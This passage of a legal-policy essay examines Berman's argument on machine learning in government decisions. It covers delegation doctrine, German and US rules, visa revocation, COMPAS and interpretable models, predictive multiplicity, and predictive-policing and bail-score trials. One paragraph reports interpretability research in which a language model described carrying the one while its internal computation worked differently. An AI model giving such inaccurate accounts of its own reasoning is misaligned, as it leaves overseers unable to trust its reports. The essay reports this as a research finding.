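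These arguments are more effective against the constitutional objection than against Berman's position. A precise objective may not be the one Congress had in mind, and turning "the public interest" into a formula is itself a policy choice. Coglianese and Lehr's claim about self-interest depends on authorized officials specifying the objective. In Berman's account of COMPAS, that condition fails because a company's programmers decided what racial equality would mean. The two positions are therefore compatible in principle, and the dispute is largely about how often officials actually make these choices.

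Disclosure would help settle the question. Coglianese and Lehr advise agencies to publish the alternative models they tried before selecting one. This would reveal the choice between equally accurate models that troubles Berman. But they accept that the Freedom of Information Act may let an agency withhold a contractor's methods as trade secrets. The public could then learn what the model was designed to achieve, but not fully how it worked.

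Coglianese and Lehr argued in 2017 that a statute that gives a decision to "the Secretary" allows the Secretary to pass it to a model. Their argument relied partly on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what the statute permits, and the argument is weaker than it was in 2017.

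### Do automated agencies still deserve their powers?

Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, think that asking whether models fit existing doctrine leaves out a larger problem. The usual defense of agencies is that Congress cannot manage a complex world alone, so it delegates power to bodies with expertise and the flexibility to respond to events. An agency that hands its decisions to software it does not understand gives up both, and so loses this justification for its power.

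Their main example is the Arkansas Department of Human Services. In 2016 it stopped sending nurses to assess how much home care disabled residents needed and used an algorithm instead, hoping to save money. The system cut an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". It negatively affected nearly half of the state's Medicaid recipients, and some severely disabled people spent hours without access to food, a toilet or medicine. In court, officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked. They had missed errors that the plaintiffs found, and often lacked the expertise to find them. A federal court ordered the agency to stop using the system.

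The Arkansas case is strong evidence that an agency can buy a system it cannot supervise. It is weaker evidence about accurate machine learning, because the system was inaccurate and, on Engstrom's description below, only a crude algorithm. The same is true of Colorado's benefits software, which applied more than 900 rules that had never gone through public notice and comment. Some contradicted federal or state law, and one had caseworkers ask applicants whether they were beggars. Programmers had in effect written law, which is an especially clear example of Berman's worry about delegation, and the problem arose without any opaque model.

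Coglianese takes nearly the opposite view of expertise from Calo and Citron. The Department of Veterans Affairs adopted an algorithm to identify veterans at high risk of suicide because it did so better than experienced psychiatrists. If expertise means getting the answer right, such an algorithm adds to it. For Calo and Citron, expertise also includes the ability to understand a decision, explain it and depart from it when circumstances change. They do not want to ban the technology, but they think agencies should choose tools that strengthen their expertise and flexibility. The suicide algorithm might pass that test, since it helps doctors decide whom to reach first and leaves the treatment to them.

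Engstrom (2024), in *The Automated State*, an essay in the *George Washington Law Review*, doubts that legislatures will pass strict new laws on government AI. A narrow definition of AI would miss the crude tools that did the damage in Arkansas, while a broad one would cover nearly everything government does. There will also be successes to weigh against the scandals. Engstrom therefore expects people to fight over these systems in court under existing law, and wants scholars to work on adapting ordinary administrative law to them, starting with how agencies actually choose and oversee their tools. Engstrom warns that heavy new procedures could slow a government that is already too cautious, and that well-funded parties would exploit them most.

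The essay also points to a drawback of Berman's rule that she does not dwell on. Courts have long declined to review how agencies choose their enforcement targets, and agencies have increasingly automated those choices. Much of the resulting secrecy comes from the law rather than the technology. Berman thus recommends predictions for decisions that judges often will not review, so any check on a biased or useless model has to come from inside the agency or from politics.

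### Germany's rule on automated decisions

Berman welcomes the use of machines where officials are free to choose, but German law seems to take the opposite approach. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act (*Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*), in force since 2017, lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion (*Ermessen*) is freedom to choose what to do once the legal conditions are met. A margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*) is latitude in judging whether certain conditions are met.

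Much of the contradiction comes from a difference in terms. Berman counts every legal limit as a constraint, so she treats an arrest as a constrained decision, even though deciding whether the facts amount to probable cause takes a great deal of judgment. The German rule fits cases that need almost no judgment, such as a fee set by a fixed scale. A program that applies the scale is not making a prediction, and the authority can explain the result by citing the rule and the facts.

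The two rules also govern different acts. Section 35a concerns binding individual decisions that no human makes. It does not cover internal choices such as where to send a patrol, which is Berman's typical use for a prediction, and it does not stop an official from consulting a model before making a decision personally. A companion provision, section 24, offers a practical answer to the broken leg problem by requiring an authority that uses automatic systems to consider relevant facts that a person raises and the system would have missed.

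Berman's principle and Germany's section 35a still disagree in some cases, because section 35a protects human judgment where the law calls for it, while Berman's principle protects the individual's chance to demand reasons. If an agency has wide freedom to choose which applicants receive a small grant, Berman's principle might let a model choose, but section 35a requires a human decision. If a statute instead entitles people to a benefit when they meet a condition, section 35a might allow a model to predict whether they meet it, provided another law authorized this. Berman would object that the applicant could not contest the prediction.

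### US rules in 2026

The main White House instruction on agency use of AI is memorandum M-25-21, which OMB issued in April 2025 to replace the Biden administration's version. It applies to all executive departments and agencies, including independent regulators. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) explains that the memorandum creates a single category of "high-impact" AI, for uses that need more care because they may affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must apply minimum risk-management practices to these uses, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Each agency's chief AI officer is now expected to advocate for AI and promote its adoption where the risk is lower.

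Like Berman's continuum, this sorting treats decisions differently according to what is at stake. But it classifies uses by their effects, whereas she looks at how tightly the law confines the decision. When the stakes are high, it adds safeguards, while she would do without the prediction. The classification can also be lenient toward agencies. In August 2026, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the federal personnel office advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category needing more scrutiny. Berman's test might well be stricter, because statutes and regulations govern federal hiring closely.

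Anyone who challenges a decision also needs to know what the model produced. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, whether an output is a federal record depends on its use, including whether the agency relied on it in making a decision. Using an AI platform does not in itself create a record. Even if the output is a record, the agency may be able to destroy it as an intermediate record once it has created the next one. A court could then have the final decision without the prediction the agency relied on.

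In national security, Berman's own field, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 told agencies to adopt AI faster and to form deeper partnerships with AI companies (DiMolfetta 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). Closer partnerships may give those companies more control over the design choices that Berman wants the public to debate.

### How later work cites the article

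The citation service scite, which shows the passage around each citation, lists works that cite Berman's article on machine learning's threat to government legitimacy and due process. One cites it as a study of policymaking in general. Another cites page 1330 for a point about regulating companies, but that page discusses design choices inside a model and does not make the point. None of these uses depends on the discretion continuum, the article's central proposal.

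Administrative-law scholars have also cited other authors for some of the points Berman makes. Engstrom cites four works that warn of a secret state run on opaque systems, and hers is not among them. Calo and Citron note that some scholars want to ban or suspend automation, and cite Frank Pasquale's similarly titled *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* (2019) rather than Berman's article.

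## The points in dispute and the evidence on them

Berman's rule depends on four claims: officials have broad discretion mainly where little is at stake, accurate models tend to be opaque, these models' errors are more arbitrary than human ones, and predictions improve the decisions that the law leaves open. Courts and researchers have tested all four, in some cases after she wrote the paper.

### Broad discretion and high stakes: the No-Fly List and visas

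If the law gives officials less discretion when more is at stake, they can tell from the law alone whether to use a prediction. Berman says only that this is true "in most instances", and the No-Fly List is a hard case. She says officials can nominate people to it freely, yet she counts the right to board an airplane among the interests that limits on discretion protect. Under *Latif v. Holder* (2014), which she cites, a listed person must receive notice, reasons and a chance to answer with evidence. But those rights begin only after the listing, when the person may already have been harmed.

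*Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* (2014) shows how much harm a careless nomination can do. In 2004 an FBI agent put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the list by filling in a form the wrong way round. Police handcuffed her at San Francisco airport in January 2005, and the State Department then revoked her visa. The agent learned of his error only in 2013, when her lawyers questioned him. The error was human, but a wrong prediction at the same step could have done the same harm and stayed hidden as long.

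Visas are an even harder case. Berman herself gives exclusion from the United States as an example of a serious error that the affected person cannot disprove. But the law gives consular officers wide discretion, because foreigners abroad have few rights against the US government. In *Department of State v. Muñoz* (2024), an officer had refused a visa to the Salvadoran husband of an American citizen, at first citing little more than a statute. The Supreme Court held that the wife had no constitutional liberty interest in her husband's admission. The officer's wide discretion does not make separation from a spouse less serious.

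The government began using AI openly in this area in 2025. In March, the State Department was launching "Catch and Revoke", a program to search student visa holders' social media for sympathy with Hamas, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported State Department plans to use AI to revoke visas of students*. The plaintiffs in a complaint against the government, published by the digital-rights group EFF (2026), allege that officials who receive a report can revoke the visa or find that the person's presence may harm foreign policy. Either step allows immigration agents to arrest and detain the person.

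Mackler's *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (2026) describes the arrest of Mahmoud Khalil, a Columbia University student, as an early test of the program. It is uncertain whether software picked him out. The government has repeatedly said that it uses AI to vet visa holders, but The Intercept (2025) reported that nobody outside the government knows exactly which tools it uses. At a trial in July 2025, an immigration official testified that many of the names his analysts checked came from Canary Mission, a website that profiles pro-Palestinian activists.

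After that nine-day trial, the *Deportation Ruling* (2025) in *AAUP v. Rubio* held that noncitizens have the same freedom of speech as citizens and that senior officials had violated it. A State Department spokesman replied that the agency had no obligation to let in foreigners who commit anti-American or antisemitic acts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Student Deportation Policy Ruled Unconstitutional*. In January 2026 the judge limited the remedy to members of the organizations that had sued, according to AIP's *International students and freedom of speech, 2*.

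Berman could answer that revoking a visa over someone's opinions was never a high-discretion decision, because she counts every legal limit on an official's discretion, including the First Amendment. That is right in principle, but an official who asked in March 2025 how much discretion the law allowed would have had to predict a ruling that came six months later.

Berman's own text contains a better answer. In her introduction she favors predictions where discretion is broad, false positives do little harm and the efficiency gains may be large. If these are separate conditions, revoking a visa fails the one about false positives. She also allows that anyone who thinks current law protects people too little may treat a decision as more constrained than the law does. This gives a sensible result for visas, but it changes the rule. Officials would have to judge the stakes for themselves, and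 the amount of legal discretion would be only a rough indication of those stakes.

### Opaque by nature, or only secret?

In 2018 Berman thought that explainable AI did not yet exist and that the most accurate models were usually the hardest to understand. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, tested the second claim on records of about 7,000 defendants from Broward County, the source of the COMPAS dispute. COMPAS, which can use up to 137 facts about a person, predicted rearrest correctly about 65 percent of the time. A simple formula using only age and number of past convictions was right about 67 percent of the time, and a more complex model did no better.

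*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (Rudin 2019) gives an even shorter readable model, which a computer found in the Broward data and which is about as accurate as COMPAS. It predicts rearrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three prior offenses. It predicts no rearrest for everyone else. Many people will object that a 19-year-old man with a clean record counts as a risk and a 19-year-old woman with the same record does not. But they can see the rule and argue about it, which is the public debate Berman wants.

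These results probably reflect the kind of data involved. Whether police rearrest someone depends on much that no court file records, so a complex model can predict it little better than a simple one. For images and free text, however, the most accurate models are neural networks that nobody can read in this way. Berman's examples include both kinds of data.

| Example | How it works | Obstacle to understanding it |
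|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a bail score | Adds points for recorded facts | None: the formula is public |
| COMPAS | Weights answers and criminal records | Trade secrecy |
| FBI terrorism score | Weights answers to 48 questions | Government secrecy |
| PredPol | Forecasts crime from past locations and times | Mainly trade secrecy, since its founders published the basic method |
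| Project Maven | Recognizes objects in aerial images | Opacity of neural networks, plus military secrecy |

The PSA shows that a score can be transparent. Its scale for missed court dates gives one point for a pending charge, one for any past conviction, two for a single missed hearing in the past two years or four for several, and one for any older missed hearing. A defendant with only a pending charge and one recent missed hearing has three points out of seven. She can check and dispute each fact. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021), which looks for better versions of the score, aims to preserve this transparency.

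Secrecy can also come from an agency's own rules. US Citizenship and Immigration Services uses a tool called Asylum Text Analytics to flag asylum applications for extra scrutiny. According to Mackler, the agency does not tell applicants when their applications are flagged, and officers need special authorization to raise the tool's findings in an interview. An applicant could answer a charge that her statement copies someone else's even if the software that flagged it is complex, but only if an officer tells her about the charge.

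Large models can now be partly explained. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced some of the internal steps by which one of Anthropic's models produced its answers. Their method gave a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also found that the model's description of its own work could be wrong. When asked how it had added two numbers, the model described carrying the one, but its internal calculation had combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit.

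A fluent explanation from such a model is therefore weak evidence of how the model reached its output. It might still be of some use in court, because judges could check the facts it contains, as they check an officer's stated grounds for a stop. But the decision would then rest on those facts, not the prediction.

Berman's strongest reply is that disclosure has limits. She thinks the government can't realistically be expected to publish the features of a model that screens travelers, since people could then evade it. In her 2020 article, she also rejects statistical evidence even from a model that everyone can read. Because readable models are available for bail and parole, the case against using them there has to rest mostly on that later argument.

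### Chance in models and chance in judges

Equally accurate models can disagree about individuals, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, searched for such models using recidivism data and found some with "wildly conflicting" predictions. This supports Berman, but they searched for the most extreme disagreement, so their result does not show how much a typical pair of models would disagree.

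*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) addresses that second question. It argues that the number of good models matters less than how far their predictions overlap, and concludes that disagreement may be much milder than the worst case suggests. It measures overlap by self-consistency, roughly the chance that two randomly chosen good models agree about a person. If a county has ten such models, and nine label a defendant high risk while the tenth does not, 36 of the 45 possible pairs agree, or 80 percent. If the models split five to five, only 20 pairs agree, or 44 percent. The choice of model hardly matters for most people if most cases look like the first, but it decides the outcome for anyone on whom the models split evenly.

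Designers can also identify the people in that second group. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical data, reports that combining several models and allowing the combination to abstain reduces conflicting predictions and improves accuracy. A court could do the same by sending cases with conflicting predictions to a judge without a score. The study also finds that larger models produce fewer conflicting predictions when their size makes them more accurate. If that holds for criminal records, a county may have to choose between a less arbitrary model and one that is easier to understand.

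Human decisions vary too, and in asylum cases they vary widely. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag 2007) analyzed about 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges. In the Miami court, one judge granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 percent. If the two had heard the same cases and granted asylum at those rates, they would have disagreed in at least 83 out of 100. By comparison, two models that are each 98 percent accurate on the same people can disagree about at most 4 in 100.

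That comparison makes the models look better than real ones, because it uses Berman's hypothetical accuracy. Real recidivism models are 67 percent accurate, so two of them could in theory disagree about 66 people in 100. Still, the Miami figures weaken her claim that human errors are less arbitrary because they rest on someone's reasons. There was a gap between immigration judges even though they give reasons and applicants can appeal.

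Policy also changes human decisions over time. The Asylumist's *Rumors of Asylum's Death Have Been Greatly Somewhat Slightly Exaggerated* (2026) reports a White House announcement that immigration courts now grant asylum in 7 percent of cases, down from over 50 percent under President Biden. The mix of cases may also have changed, so the fall does not measure how differently judges would treat the same applicant.

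A defender of Berman can reply that an applicant who loses before a harsh judge may still win on appeal, whereas if every court buys the same model, it will make the same mistake about the same person each time. This reply works best against a single national system whose output officials follow closely. Much therefore depends on how officials respond to the output, and *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) observes that there has been little evidence on whether disagreement between models changes people's final decisions.

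### Predictive policing and bail scores in practice

Berman's case for using predictions in police patrols relies partly on tests in Los Angeles, where a model predicted about twice as much crime as human analysts did. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler et al., 2015) describes the tests, in which officers received patrol maps from either the model or an analyst on randomly chosen days. Patrols using the model's maps reduced crime by an average of 7.4 percent, while those using the analysts' maps had no significant effect. Some of the researchers had founded PredPol, which sold the method, so independent results matter.

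*Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, 2014) compared police districts in Louisiana that used forecasts with districts that used ordinary crime maps, and found no significant difference in property crime. The trial was small and not all commanders followed the plan, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Berman notes that officers in Lincoln, Nebraska, thought the software mostly gave them information they already had.

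Whether forecasts make patrols fairer depends heavily on the data. Suppose two neighborhoods have the same amount of drug crime, but police have recorded ten offenses in one and nine in the other. A model sends the patrol to the first, where officers find more offenses, while nobody records those in the second. The next forecast is more lopsided, although both neighborhoods still have the same amount of drug crime. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, even though survey data suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

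That was a simulation, and PredPol said it did not use its product to forecast drug crime. Victims report most burglaries and car thefts, so those records depend less on where police patrol. In the Los Angeles trial, *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between days when police used the model's maps and days when they used the analysts'. Berman had hoped a model would make patrols fairer, but this one made them neither measurably fairer nor less fair than the analysts had.

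The same kind of feedback can affect scores for individuals. ICE's Hurricane Score estimated how likely an immigrant under supervision was to stop checking in. Mackler reports that one input was how closely the person was already supervised. Closer supervision raised the score, which could then justify even closer supervision.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which it describes as the first real-world trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions. In randomly selected cases, the judge at a first bail hearing received the PSA's scores and a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. In the other cases, the judge decided without them. Overall, the scores made little difference to the judge's decisions.

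*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) uses the same trial to compare the judge alone, the judge with the recommendation, and the recommendation alone. The recommendations did not make the judge's use of cash bail more accurate, and following them automatically would generally have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge. The recommendations also called for unnecessary cash bail more often for non-white defendants than for white ones. The trial covered only one county and one simple score, so it cannot settle the matter. But most other studies are laboratory experiments or comparisons of courts before and after they adopted a score, according to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of the research. In those comparisons, something other than the score may have caused the change.

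Even if the PSA changes judges' decisions, the effect might not carry over fully to defendants. *Triage Score* (2026), which draws on a later trial of the PSA in Utah, cautions that someone a judge decides to release may stay in jail on another charge.

The Dane County result gives Berman mixed support. Bail is a constrained decision, the kind to which she expects predictions to add little, and the prediction added little here. But she also fears that people will defer to a computer so readily that its prediction decides the case, and this judge mostly did not defer to it.

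Immigration officers may behave differently from a judge at a hearing. According to Fortune (2024), DHS said that the Hurricane Score only informed human decisions. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, argues that the department uses such human review to avoid classifying tools as high-risk, and that this defense rests on a fallacy. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* does list Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app, as high-impact. But according to Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, ICE has called the app's results a "definitive" determination of immigration status, and the app misidentified the same woman twice during one raid. An officer whose agency calls a match definitive has much less reason to question it than the judge in Dane County had to question a bail score.
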